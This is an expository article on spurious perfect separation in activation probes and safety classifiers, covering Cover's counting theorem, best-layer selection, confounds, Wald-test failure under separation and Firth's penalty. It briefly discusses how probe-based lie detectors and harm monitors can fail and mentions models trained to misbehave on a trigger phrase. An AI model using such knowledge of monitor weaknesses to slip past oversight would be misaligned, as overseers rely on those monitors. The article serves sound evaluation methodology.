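# Spurious perfect separation in interpretability probes and safety classifiers

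## Probes, classifiers and what perfect separation can mean

A large language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or a piece of one). A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained on activations to predict a label such as "harmful" or "true". A safety classifier is any classifier that flags harmful inputs, outputs or behaviour, whether it classifies activations or plain text.

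Researchers use probes to learn what a model represents, and developers use them to monitor models. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a typical case. Researchers collected activations while Llama-3-8B, a small open model, processed true and false statements. They then trained a linear classifier on the activations to predict whether each statement was true. With activations from layer 12 and some preprocessing, the classifier classified 94% of a test set correctly.

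Some probes and safety classifiers make no errors when tested. The model may represent the labelled property clearly, but the classifier may instead have learned something else that accompanied the label in the data, or the test may have been too small for an error to appear. Perfect separation is spurious when anything other than the labelled property causes it.

### How a linear probe works

Write h for the activation vector of one input, with d numbers in it. A linear probe has a weight for each of those numbers, collected in a vector w, and an offset b. Its score is

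s = w·h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b.

The probe predicts the positive class when its score s exceeds a threshold, usually zero. Logistic regression, the most common way to fit a probe, turns the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−s), and finds the weights w and bias b that make the observed labels most probable. Scores of 4 and −1 give probabilities of 0.98 and 0.27, respectively.

Suppose that activations had only two numbers, and that a researcher had six prompts and two candidate probes:

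| Prompt | Activation h | Score with w = (2, −1), b = −1 | Score with w = (0.5, 1), b = −2.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful 1 | (3, 1) | 4 | 0.25 |
| Harmful 2 | (2, 2.5) | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Harmful 3 | (1, 2) | −1 | 0.25 |
| Harmless 1 | (1, 1.5) | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| Harmless 2 | (0, 1) | −2 | −1.25 |
| Harmless 3 | (0, 2) | −3 | −0.25 |

At a threshold of zero, the probe with weights (2, −1) misses one harmful prompt. Its accuracy, the share of cases it gets right, is 5/6. Its recall, the share of positive cases it flags, is 2/3. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. This probe correctly ranks eight of the nine pairs of a harmful and a harmless prompt, so its AUROC is 0.89.

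Unlike AUROC, recall depends on the threshold. If the researcher lowers the threshold to −1.5, the same probe catches all three harmful prompts with one false alarm, and the AUROC stays at 0.89. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) gives a larger example, in which five thresholds on a single set of scores produced recalls from 0.780 to 0.950. At a recall of 0.950, only 35% of the flagged cases were true positives. An AUROC of 1.0 therefore means that some threshold separates the test cases without error, but the developer may have set a different one.

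An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and values near 0 mean that the ranking is backwards. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports a probe on the model Gemma 4 that had a near-perfect AUROC on three tests for known confounds but ranked another dataset mostly backwards, with an AUROC of 0.171.

The probe with weights (0.5, 1) puts all six prompts on the correct side. Statisticians call this complete separation, meaning that some linear combination of the predictors puts every case of one class above a threshold and every case of the other class below it. Logistic regression without a penalty on the weights then has no finite best fit. Complete separation on the data used for fitting is close to worthless as evidence, even though it looks like a strong result.

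### Why separation on the training data is cheap

In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover counted how many ways of labelling a set of points a flat boundary can reproduce. With N points and two labels there are 2^N labellings. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the number of separable ones by adding points one at a time. Take a labelling of the existing points that some boundary reproduces, and add a new point. If a separating boundary can pass exactly through the new point, a tiny shift puts the point on either side, and one labelling turns into two. If no such boundary exists, the new point can take only one label. The labellings that double are the ones a boundary can reproduce while also passing through a given point, and that extra constraint uses up one dimension. Hence

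C(N + 1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d − 1),

where C(N, d) is the number of separable labellings of N points in d dimensions.

Cover's basic formula is for boundaries through the origin. A probe's offset b acts as one more dimension, which changes the count to twice the sum of the binomial coefficients "N − 1 choose i" for i from 0 to d. *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) gives this expression as the maximum for any set of points. Dividing the count by 2^N gives the share of labellings that a linear probe can reproduce. This share equals the probability of getting at most d heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin.

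When N is at most d + 1, the tosses cannot give more than d heads, so every labelling is separable. At N = 2(d + 1), which is close to 2d when d is large, exactly half of the labellings are separable. In a plane, a straight line can reproduce all 8 labellings of three points, 14 of the 16 labellings of four, and 32 of the 64 labellings of six. If the labels in the table above had been assigned by coin toss, a line would still have separated the prompts half the time.

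Real probes work in far more than two dimensions. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) used 750 prompts and activations of 5,120 numbers. Since 750 is far below 5,121, a boundary can separate any of the 2^750 ways to put two labels on those prompts. The same holds for the three labels in the paper's task, because a linear function can take any chosen value at each of 750 such points. It would take 10,242 prompts for half of all random labellings to be inseparable. The separable share drops abruptly around that number, from about 99% with 10,000 prompts to fewer than 1% with 10,500.

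All this assumes that the points are in general position, meaning that no three lie on a line, no four on a plane, and so on. Pastore, Rotondo and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical learning theory of structured data*, call this a weak condition, since random points from a distribution that covers the whole space satisfy it with probability 1. If the activations lie in a flat subspace of k dimensions, the count applies with k in place of d. More broadly, *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) notes that points outside general position have fewer separable labellings. A curved surface with few dimensions doesn't guarantee such a reduction, because points on it can still be in general position in the larger space.

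Cover's count includes all possible labellings, most of which are meaningless. In real data, as Pastore and colleagues point out, similar inputs usually have similar labels. The count shows that, with fewer examples than dimensions, a perfect fit to the training data exists whatever the labels are, but it does not show that a given probe is spurious.

### Small test sets and the best of many layers

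The usual remedy is to test on held-out data, which the researcher did not use for fitting or for choosing the layer, penalty or threshold. A boundary fitted to arbitrary labels captures no pattern that carries over to new cases, so its score on them falls towards chance. In cross-validation, a common form of this test, the researcher divides the data into several parts, or folds, trains a probe on all but one fold and tests it on the remaining one, repeating this for each fold.

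A probe can separate a small test set perfectly by chance. With five positive and five negative cases, there are 252 ways to choose which five cases get the top five scores, and random scores make all of them equally likely. Only one puts every positive case on top, so a probe that scores at random gets an AUROC of 1.0 about 0.4% of the time. If a researcher tests 32 layers and reports the best, the chance of getting a 1.0 rises to 1 − (251/252)^32, or about 12%, assuming the layers are independent. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the true figure is lower, but researchers also try several token positions, penalties and prompt wordings, which raises it.

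Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, allowed samples of this size, keeping a layer in their analysis if each fold had at least five cases per class. But they averaged over five folds, so random scores would give a perfect result only if they separated the classes perfectly in every fold. With five cases per class, the probability of that is about one in a trillion if the folds are independent.

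*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) directly measures how much choosing the best of many layers can inflate a probe's score. The researchers retrained their probes on shuffled labels, which left nothing to learn. The mean AUROC over all layers was 0.488, close to the 0.5 expected by chance, but the best layer reached up to 0.622, depending on the model and the style of the text. Probes trained on the real labels scored 0.71 to 0.77. A best-layer score should be compared with 0.622 rather than 0.488, so the real labels still gave higher scores, but by a smaller margin than the comparison with the mean suggests.

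The same caution applies to the probe results for 20 model variants in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026). The mean AUROC across layers is near 0.5 for most variants, while the best layer's AUROC ranges from 0.60 to 0.86. The paper interprets a large gap between the two as a sign that the signal is concentrated in particular layers. That may be true, but taking the maximum of 15 to 47 noisy AUROCs also produces a gap.

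*Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI* (2026) gives a rule of thumb for the noise in an AUROC estimate. The standard error is at most about 1/(2√N), where N is the size of the smaller class. This bound is 0.04 when N is 150, 0.08 when N is 40 and 0.22 when N is 5.

Researchers can avoid the selection effect by choosing the layer without the test data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 32 layers by cross-validation within the training set before using the evaluation sets. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) uses nested cross-validation, which separates the inner folds used for selection from the outer folds used for scoring, and finds that its simpler procedure had overstated the AUROC by at most 0.010. Selection does not always inflate scores much, but readers cannot know this without such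 a check. Held-out scores also become less useful for choosing between probes when they are close to the maximum. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026), with 100 examples per class, every penalty strength reached a cross-validated AUROC of about 1, so the choice of probe depended on a tie-breaking rule.

A classifier that makes no errors on a test can still make a fair number in use. If the true error rate is p, the chance of no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. Zero errors in 50 cases are therefore compatible with an error rate of about 6%. A monitor that raises no false alarms on 300 harmless messages could still have a false alarm rate of 1%, or 10,000 false alarms per million harmless messages. The bound assumes that the test cases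 are independent and resemble those in real use. Fifty prompts built from the same three templates provide much less evidence than fifty independent prompts.

### Rival explanations

Overfitting is one explanation for perfect separation, and Cover's count shows how easily it can happen. The classifier fits accidental patterns in its training cases that do not recur in new cases.

Leakage is information about the label that reaches the classifier in the test but would be absent in real use. A paraphrase of a training question may turn up in the test set, a transcript may contain a grader's verdict, or a researcher may choose settings by looking at test scores. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) acknowledges a slight leak of this last kind in its own procedure. The point at which researchers take the activations can cause a related problem. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, wanted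 a probe to detect whether a model had seen a benchmark's questions during training. Activations taken after the correct answer reflect how well the model can answer the question, which prior exposure improves. The probe would then only duplicate information from the suspicious test scores it was supposed to explain, so Braun takes activations before the answer.

A confound is a property other than the intended one that varies with the label in the data and can be used to predict it. A notorious example comes from training-data detection, where several standard datasets use older texts as the "seen" class and newer texts as the "unseen" class, so the classes also differ in topic and style. Braun cites work by Das and colleagues, who reached high scores on such datasets with classifiers that had no access to the model. An earlier probe by Liu and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.698 on one of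 these datasets, but it scored only 0.540 and 0.519 where the seen and unseen items came from the same source and period. Most of the drop probably reflects the missing confound, though some may reflect weaker memorization, because the models in that test had been trained on the items only once or twice.

An artefact of construction arises when researchers build the data or the model in a way that makes the classes differ more sharply than they would elsewhere. For example, if one language model writes all the deceptive examples and people write the honest ones, the researchers have introduced a confound into the data. An artefact in the model is harder to classify. Training a model to misbehave on a trigger phrase may create a strong internal signal for that trigger. A probe that detects this signal is correct about that model, but it may be useless on a model whose bad behaviour developed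 in another way.

The remaining possibility is that the probe has found a real feature, meaning that the model computes the property and the probe's direction tracks it. Such a probe should keep working when the wording, format and source of the inputs change. Probes commonly rely partly on a real feature and partly on a confound, and a perfect score doesn't show how much they rely on each.

### What each check can rule out

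| Check | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Overfitting; a test procedure that would reward any labels | Confounds, artefacts |
| Control task | Success by memorising inputs | Confounds outside the control's design |
| Random held-out split | Overfitting to individual cases | Near-copies, confounds, artefacts |
| Split grouped by item | Leakage through copies and paraphrases | Confounds that run across items |
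| Split by source | Confounds peculiar to one source | Confounds common to all sources; artefacts in the model |

A random held-out split is the most common check, and people expect too much of it. It exposes overfitting, because accidents of individual cases differ between the halves, but it cannot expose a confound that both halves share. Suppose that every harmful prompt in a dataset ends with a full stop and every harmless one with a question mark. If a researcher trains a probe on a random half and the probe learns the punctuation, it will also score 100% on the other half, and it would do so even with a million test cases.

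Shuffling labels also fails to reveal confounds. The researcher permutes the labels, retrains the probe and expects a score near chance on held-out data. But shuffling breaks the label's link to both the confound and the real feature, so a probe that relies entirely on punctuation passes. The probes of Sahoo and colleagues passed a permutation test with p < 0.0002, although each label in their data coincided with a source dataset. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* concludes from its shuffled labels that the probe responds to correctness and not to "spurious structure", which the test cannot establish. *To See or To Please* (2026) overreaches in a similar way. Its probes detect whether a model received an image with an accuracy of at least 0.99. To rebut the objection that any two kinds of input might be separable in a model's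 activations, the paper assigns random labels to inputs of a single kind and finds no layer above 0.53. This rules out overfitting but doesn't answer the objection, because the control doesn't compare two kinds of input.

Control tasks are similar to shuffled labels but more demanding. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied part-of-speech probes on the language model ELMo. They randomly gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. Words recur between training and test data, so a probe can do well on this task, but only by memorising each word's tag. They called the gap between real accuracy and control accuracy selectivity. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a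 selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes were about equally accurate on real tags, but the control task showed that the network could memorise far more, although the linear probe also memorised a great deal.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike language. In real text "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag, so the ideal solution is to memorise each word's tag. The objection is fair for linguistics, but control tasks can still help detect spurious separation, because a researcher can build one around a suspected confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether an activation taken from a chain of reasoning, once inserted elsewhere, leads to a successful answer. Activations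 from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels only among activations from the same position, which kept the link between position and success. The real probes beat this control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.28 AUROC for one model and 0.26 for the other. Position alone therefore does not explain the probes' scores, though another confound still might.

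Changing the split between training and test data can remove a confound instead of measuring it. A split grouped by item keeps all versions of a question, or both halves of a matched pair, on the same side. Broader groups make the test harder. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) leaves entire types of scenario out of training so that a probe cannot rely on recurring settings. A split by source trains on some datasets and tests on others, which requires each class to come from more than one source. If all the deductive problems come from one dataset and all the inductive ones from another, no split can separate the type of reasoning from the dataset, and the researcher has to collect different data. Braun's standard for such data is that someone who sees only the text should do no better than chance at guessing which set an item belongs to.

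A classifier that uses only surface text is a quick test of that standard. If simple word counts separate the classes, a probe's success on activations is weak evidence about what the model has computed. Subtracting the surface classifier's contribution is less reliable than it sounds. When Braun tried a correction of this kind, the p-value of his one nominally significant result rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745 once he allowed for the uncertainty in the correction itself.

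Another baseline is the input embedding, often called layer 0, which holds the token vectors before the model processes them. Leung (2026), in *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*, trained probes to tell positive from negative adjectives in Gemma 3 1B, a small open model. No adjective from the test set appeared in training, and a shuffled-label control showed no problem. At layer 0, the probe was already 100% accurate on the 48 held-out prompts. Different words such as "glorious" and "wonderful" have similar embeddings, so the probe could still use word similarity as a shortcut on adjectives it had not seen. Leung then added negation, so that "not terrible" counted as positive and "not wonderful" as negative, and neither the adjective nor the "not" alone predicted the label. With this change, accuracy was exactly 50% at layer 0 and reached 100% by layer 8. The final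 scores were the same in both experiments, but the separation depended on the model's processing only in the one with negation.

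## Why a perfectly predictive variable gets an inflated coefficient

Most software prints coefficients for separated data even though no finite best fit exists. The separating variable typically gets a very large coefficient and an even larger standard error, so the best predictor in the model looks statistically insignificant. Ranking features by weight can therefore overstate this variable's importance, while dropping features with high p-values can remove it from the model.

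### Separation and overlap

Statisticians call the best fit of a logistic regression its maximum likelihood estimate. Albert and Anderson (1984), in *On the existence of maximum likelihood estimates in logistic regression models*, worked out which datasets have one. Code the two labels as y = 1 and y = −1, and let s = w·x + b be the score of a case with predictors x. Every dataset then fits one of these descriptions:

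- Complete separation: some choice of w and b makes y·s positive for every case.
- Quasi-complete separation: no choice achieves that, but some choice other than all zeros puts no case on the wrong side, with at least one case of each class exactly on the threshold. (If only one class had cases there, a small change in b would move them to the correct side and complete the separation.)
- Overlap: every choice other than all zeros puts at least one case on the wrong side.

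*The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) summarises the theorem that the maximum likelihood estimate exists, meaning that every coefficient is finite, only when the classes overlap.

A survey about a lake in Texas shows what happens otherwise. Rusch, Sablica and Hornik (2026), in *Overlapped We Stand, Separated We Fall*, used logistic regression to predict which of 659 people had visited Lake Somerville. The predictors were the cost of a visit, the cost of visiting Lake Conroe instead, and whether the person had paid Lake Somerville's annual user fee. Everyone who paid the fee also visited, which makes this quasi-complete separation. The statistics program R gave these results:

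| Predictor | Coefficient | Standard error | Wald p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | −0.14 | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| Cost of visiting Lake Somerville | −0.114 | 0.012 | below 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Annual fee paid | 15.98 | 602.91 | 0.98 |
| Cost of visiting Lake Conroe | 0.115 | 0.012 | below 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

The Wald test, the default in most regression tables, divides a coefficient by its standard error and compares the result with a normal distribution. Taken at face value, the results mean that the fee multiplies the odds of a visit by e^15.98, or about 8.7 million, yet that there is no evidence it has any effect. R took 15 iterations to fit the model and gave no warning.

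### A worked example

Suppose that a developer has 100 labelled prompts and wants to know whether a certain phrase predicts malice.

| | Malicious | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase present | 40 | 0 |
| Phrase absent | 20 | 40 |

No benign prompt contains the phrase, so the data show quasi-complete separation. A classifier that scores a prompt 1 if it contains the phrase and 0 otherwise puts 40 malicious prompts above a threshold of zero and the other 60 prompts, which include both classes, exactly on it.

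Let x be 1 if the phrase is present and 0 if not. The score b + wx is the log-odds of malice, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability of malice. Prompts without the phrase have log-odds b, and the best value of b is ln(20/40) = −0.69. Prompts with the phrase have log-odds t = b + w. Since w can take any value, so can t, whatever b is, and we can fit the two groups separately.

The 40 prompts with the phrase are all malicious, so they contribute

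40 ln p = −40 ln(1 + e^−t)

to the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability of the observed labels. The slope of this expression is 40(1 − p), which is positive for every finite t. A larger t always fits better, and the contribution approaches its upper limit of zero without reaching it. The whole log-likelihood approaches −38.19, the contribution of the 60 prompts without the phrase. Under complete separation it would approach zero, because every label would become certain.

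Most software looks for the maximum with Newton's method, which divides the slope by the curvature to decide how far to move. The curvature here is 40p(1 − p), so the step is

40(1 − p) / 40p(1 − p) = 1/p = 1 + e^−t.

Starting from t = 0, the first step moves t to 2, and the next four move it to 3.14, 4.18, 5.19 and 6.20. Each step after the first adds about 1 to t and shrinks the remaining gap in the log-likelihood, about 40e^−t, by a factor of about 2.7. The steps stay this long even when the log-likelihood is barely improving.

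Programs stop when the difference between two consecutive iterations falls below a preset tolerance, which is how Kimball, Shantz and colleagues (2018) define convergence in *Confronting Quasi-Separation in Logistic Mixed Effects for Linguistic Data*. With the same 100 prompts, a program that stops once a step improves the log-likelihood by less than 10⁻⁴ ends at t = 14.2, while one with a tolerance of 10⁻⁸ ends at t = 23.2. Each tenfold tightening of the tolerance adds about 2.3 to the coefficient.

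### Why the Wald test fails

The standard error comes from the curvature of the log-likelihood at the point where the program stopped. For the phrase coefficient w it is the square root of 1/(40p(1 − p)) + 0.075, where the second term comes from the prompts without the phrase. The stopping point changes the results as follows:

| Log-odds t at the stop | Coefficient w | Log-likelihood below its limit | Standard error of w | Wald p-value |
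|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.69 | 5.1 | 0.56 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 5 | 5.69 | 0.27 | 1.96 | 0.004 |
| 10 | 10.69 | 0.0018 | 23.5 | 0.65 |
| 15 | 15.69 | 0.000012 | 286 | 0.96 |
| 20 | 20.69 | 0.00000008 | 3,483 | 0.995 |

When t increases by 1, the coefficient increases by 1, but the standard error eventually grows by a factor of about 1.65. The ratio of coefficient to standard error therefore falls towards zero, and the p-value rises towards 1. In effect, the Wald test approximates the log-likelihood with a parabola that matches its curvature at the estimate. At t = 20 the estimate is w = 20.69, where the log-likelihood is almost flat, so the parabola is nearly as high at w = 0 as at the estimate. The actual log-likelihood drops steeply as w moves back towards zero.

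Statisticians call this the Hauck-Donner effect, and it can also occur with finite estimates. Yee (2020), in *On the Hauck-Donner Effect in Wald Tests*, says it occurs when the Wald statistic doesn't always increase as the estimate moves away from the null value. He proves that it can occur in a two-by-two table only if the log odds ratio is at least 2, which is a strong association.

The likelihood-ratio test avoids the problem by comparing the fit with and without the variable. Without the phrase as a variable, the best model gives every prompt a 60% chance of being malicious, and its log-likelihood is 60 ln 0.6 + 40 ln 0.4 = −67.30. With the phrase included, the log-likelihood approaches −38.19. Twice the difference is 58.2, for a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ on a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. The stopping point hardly matters, because the log-likelihood is already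 within 0.002 of its limit at t = 10.

The score test uses only the slope and curvature at w = 0, so it never needs the infinite estimate. For this table its statistic is 44.4 and its p-value is about 3 × 10⁻¹¹. Rainey (2024), in *Hypothesis Tests under Separation*, finds that the likelihood-ratio and score tests behave in the usual way under separation, while Wald p-values can be nonsensical. Rusch and colleagues are more cautious about the likelihood-ratio test because they hold that its standard large-sample theory no longer applies. An exact calculation does not rely on that theory. If someone shuffled the 60 malicious and 40 benign labels at random, the chance that all 40 prompts with the phrase would be malicious is about 3 × 10⁻¹³. Every method except the Wald test gives a very small p-value, though the exact values differ.

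### How to read the coefficient

The coefficient of 20.69 means that the data place no upper limit on the association, but they do place a lower one. A profile-likelihood interval shows this lower limit by including all the values that a likelihood-ratio test wouldn't reject. CTSpedia's *Infinite Estimates* has a smaller example, in which all 20 people with a risk factor had the outcome and 10 of the 20 without it did. The Wald p-value was 0.95, but the 95% profile-likelihood interval for the odds ratio ran from 8.4 to infinity. The same method gives an interval from about 38 to infinity for the phrase's odds ratio. The Wald interval for the phrase's coefficient, at t = 20, runs from about −6,800 to 6,800, which is too wide to be useful.

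The size of the printed coefficient depends on the software. UCLA's *What is complete or quasi-complete separation in logistic/probit regression* fits the same ten cases in old versions of four statistics packages. The coefficient of the separating variable was 6.97 in SAS, 17.9 in SPSS and 19.2 in R, while Stata dropped the variable and seven of the cases. The other variable had a coefficient of −0.12 in all four. Someone who read these numbers as effect sizes would conclude that the effect was almost three times as large in R as in SAS.

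If the developer finds a single benign prompt that contains the phrase, the classes overlap and the estimate becomes ln 80 = 4.38, with a standard error of 1.05 and a Wald p-value of about 3 × 10⁻⁵. The evidence for an association is slightly weaker than before, but the Wald test now detects it. A phrase with a coefficient of 20 therefore isn't necessarily a better sign of malice than one with a coefficient of 4. The difference may only mean that nobody has yet collected a benign prompt containing the first phrase.

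### Detecting separation

Large coefficients and standard errors are a useful but unreliable hint of perfect separation. When Rusch and colleagues refitted the lake survey data with a model for the logarithm of the probability instead of the log-odds, the fee had a coefficient of 0.72, a standard error of 0.08 and a tiny p-value, all of which look ordinary. But the model gave a fee payer only an 80% chance of having visited, although every fee payer had, and the only sign of trouble was a series of warnings during fitting.

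Software warnings can miss separation or appear when there is none. R warns when fitted probabilities are numerically 0 or 1. It missed the separation in the original lake model, but gave this warning for a model of psychiatric screening data in which the classes overlapped. SAS uses a rule of thumb, described in its *Regression Action Set*. It reports complete separation if every prediction matches its label at convergence. It reports quasi-complete separation if, after at least eight iterations, some case has a predicted probability of at least 0.95 for its own label and at least one standardised coefficient has a variance above 5,000. The documentation describes this second check as "less foolproof". When SAS's logistic procedure detects separation, it reports the results of the last iteration, but a SAS support note advises against using them for Wald inference.

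Linear programming, which maximises a linear expression under linear constraints, can test for separation without a fitted model. In their simulations, Candès and Sur chose w and b to maximise the sum of y·s over all cases, subject to y·s ≥ 0 for every case and every coefficient lying between −1 and 1. The bounds on the coefficients keep the maximum finite. Setting w and b to zero always satisfies the constraints, so the maximum is at least zero. A positive maximum means the data are completely or quasi-completely separable.

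For the phrase table, the malicious prompts without the phrase require b ≥ 0 and the benign ones require −b ≥ 0, so b must be zero. The malicious prompts with the phrase require b + w ≥ 0, so w can rise to its cap of 1. The sum is then 40, and the non-zero weight shows that the phrase is the source of the separation. A benign prompt with the phrase would add the constraint −(b + w) ≥ 0, which would force both w and the maximum to zero.

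Rounding errors make it hard to recognise an exact zero. In the lake survey, an R package with a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ finds one infinite coefficient, but with a tolerance of 10⁻¹⁶ it would report three. Rusch and colleagues' package, divoRce, offers exact fractions to avoid this problem. Their full diagnosis of a model for 6,544 Ohio voters took about 35 minutes on a laptop, while a check for overlap in another model of the same data took less than half a second.

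### Why dropping the variable is a poor remedy

Analysts who see an enormous standard error often remove the variable, which can discard a useful predictor. In the Ohio data, the model predicted who voted in the 2004 general election partly from the mix of party registrations in each person's household. None of the 757 people whose household mix was recorded as "unknown" voted. The coefficient for that category was −6.43 with a Wald p-value of 0.84, so an analyst might well have dropped it and lost a perfect prediction for almost 12% of the sample. With a small penalty, the coefficient became −4.02 and its p-value fell below 2 × 10⁻¹⁶.

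*Robust model-based estimation for binary outcomes in genomics studies* (Park, Lipka and Eck, 2021) makes the same objection about genetic markers: removing those with uninterpretable effects often means removing the ones with the strongest associations. The remaining coefficients can also become biased, because variables correlated with the removed one absorb part of its effect. Stata avoids this bias by also removing the perfectly predicted cases, so its remaining coefficient in the UCLA example was the same as in the other packages. Under quasi-complete separation, an analyst can leave the model unchanged if only the other coefficients matter.

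There can still be good reasons to exclude a variable. It may be a copy of the label under another name, which is leakage, or it may be a phrase from a template that the developer used only for malicious prompts. The coefficient is infinite whether the phrase is a real sign of malice or an accident of data collection, so identifying these problems requires knowing where the data came from. Deleting the phrase from a safety classifier's inputs may not remove the confound, because other words from the same template can also predict the label.

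### When more data would help

Separation by chance becomes rarer as samples grow. In *Randomization-Based Inference for MCP-Mod*, Pin, Bretz and colleagues (2025) simulated a drug trial with four dose groups, a yes-or-no outcome and no real effect. Separation occurred in 18.02% of 10,000 simulated trials with 49 patients, 3.36% of those with 98, and none of those with 490.

With many predictors, the ratio of predictors to cases matters more than the number of cases. Candès and Sur studied n cases with p predictors from a multivariate normal distribution, where the labels follow a logistic model. As n and p grow with a fixed ratio p/n, there is a threshold for that ratio. Below it the probability that the estimate exists goes to 1, and above it that probability goes to 0. If the predictors carry no information about the label, the threshold is the smallest value that

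E[max(cY − Z, 0)²]

takes for any number c. Here E is the average, Y is a random label coded as 1 or −1, and Z is an independent standard normal variable. With balanced labels the best c is zero, and the threshold is half the average of Z², or 1/2, which agrees with Cover's result. If 90% of the labels belong to one class, the threshold drops to 0.255. In simulations with 4,000 cases and 50 repetitions for each setting, the estimate always existed below a ratio of 0.24 and never above 0.28.

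For a probe on activations of 5,120 numbers, a 90/10 split raises the threshold from about 10,240 examples to about 20,100. Safety datasets with few harmful cases are therefore easier to separate by chance than their size suggests. Correlations between the predictors don't change the threshold, as long as no predictor is an exact linear combination of the others. These figures are only a guide, because activations may not follow a normal distribution. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate in high-dimensional binary response generalized linear models* (2019) extends the result to other two-class models and to elliptical distributions, a broader family that includes the normal.

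A real signal lowers the threshold further, towards zero as the predictors become more informative, because cases with strong signals rarely have the wrong label and so the classes overlap less. An infinite estimate can therefore result from too many dimensions, a strong real feature, or both. Collecting more data can bring the ratio below the threshold, and *Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression* (2023) points out that some methods for correcting high-dimensional estimates work only when the ratio is below it.

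Park and colleagues conclude that separation is a sampling problem, because its probability goes to zero as the number of cases grows and the number of predictors stays fixed. That holds if every predictor has some chance of a counterexample. Rusch and colleagues allow that separation can instead be a property of the process that produces the data. If the developer's template puts the phrase only into malicious prompts, ten times as many prompts from the same source would give a table with counts of 400, 0, 200 and 400. The estimate would still be infinite, and the likelihood-ratio statistic would rise from 58 to 582. Only prompts from a source where benign users also write the phrase could break the separation.

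## What penalised and regularised estimation repairs, and what it leaves

Penalised estimation, which machine-learning researchers call regularisation, subtracts a penalty for large coefficients from the log-likelihood. Under separation the log-likelihood flattens as a coefficient grows, so a penalty that keeps rising eventually outweighs the gain, and the best-fitting coefficients become finite. A penalty can also reduce a probe's reliance on weak accidental patterns in its training data. But if a confound always accompanies the labelled property, no penalty can show which of the two the probe has learned.

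### Firth's penalty

The statistician David Firth proposed his penalty in 1993 for a different problem. In small samples, maximum likelihood estimates tend to lie too far from zero, and he wanted to reduce that bias. His method maximises

log-likelihood + ½ ln |XᵀWX|.

Here X is the table of predictors, with a row for each case and a column of ones for the intercept, and W is a diagonal matrix of p(1 − p) values, one for each case. XᵀWX is the Fisher information, which measures how precisely the data determine the coefficients, and the bars stand for its determinant. Bayesian statisticians call this penalty the Jeffreys prior. *Progression to the mean* (2026) describes it as a popular prior that shrinks estimates mildly and has no setting to tune.

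Heinze and Schemper (2002) presented Firth's method as a solution to separation because its estimates stayed finite. They conjectured that the estimates are always finite, and Kosmidis and Firth (2018) proved it in *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models*. As any coefficient goes to infinity, the determinant of the Fisher information falls to zero and its logarithm goes to minus infinity, so the penalised likelihood must reach its maximum at finite values. The proof requires the design matrix X to have full rank, meaning that no predictor is an exact linear combination of the others.

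The table of 100 prompts from the previous section shows the penalty at work. Forty malicious prompts and no benign ones contained the phrase, while 20 malicious and 40 benign ones did not. Let p be the predicted probability of malice with the phrase and q the probability without it. The determinant is then 40p(1 − p) × 60q(1 − q). Half its logarithm adds ½ ln p + ½ ln(1 − p) to the contribution of the prompts with the phrase, which becomes

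40.5 ln p + 0.5 ln(1 − p).

This is the log-likelihood of 40.5 malicious prompts and half a benign one. The same happens to the prompts without the phrase, so the method amounts to adding 0.5 to each cell of the table. The odds ratio is (40.5 × 40.5)/(0.5 × 20.5), or about 160, and the coefficient is 5.08. A prompt with the phrase has a 98.8% predicted probability of being malicious instead of 100%.

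### Intervals after Firth's correction

The coefficient now has a standard error of 1.45, which gives a rough 95% interval of 9 to 2,700 for the odds ratio. This Wald interval is symmetric around the coefficient, but the penalised log-likelihood is lopsided, and Heinze and Schemper found that profile intervals are often preferable. To build one, an analyst fixes the phrase's coefficient at some value, refits the intercept and records the penalised log-likelihood. The interval contains every value whose penalised log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum, which is half the 95% cut-off of the chi-squared distribution.

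For this table, the profile interval for the odds ratio runs from about 21 to 20,600. The lower limit is well supported, because a weak association would make 40 malicious prompts out of 40 very unlikely. Towards the upper limit, the penalised log-likelihood falls by only about half a unit for each unit of the coefficient, because only the added half of a benign prompt counts against a larger value. Kosmidis and Firth also point out that there are only finitely many possible datasets for given predictors, so the method can produce only finitely many intervals, and a large enough true coefficient lies outside all of them.

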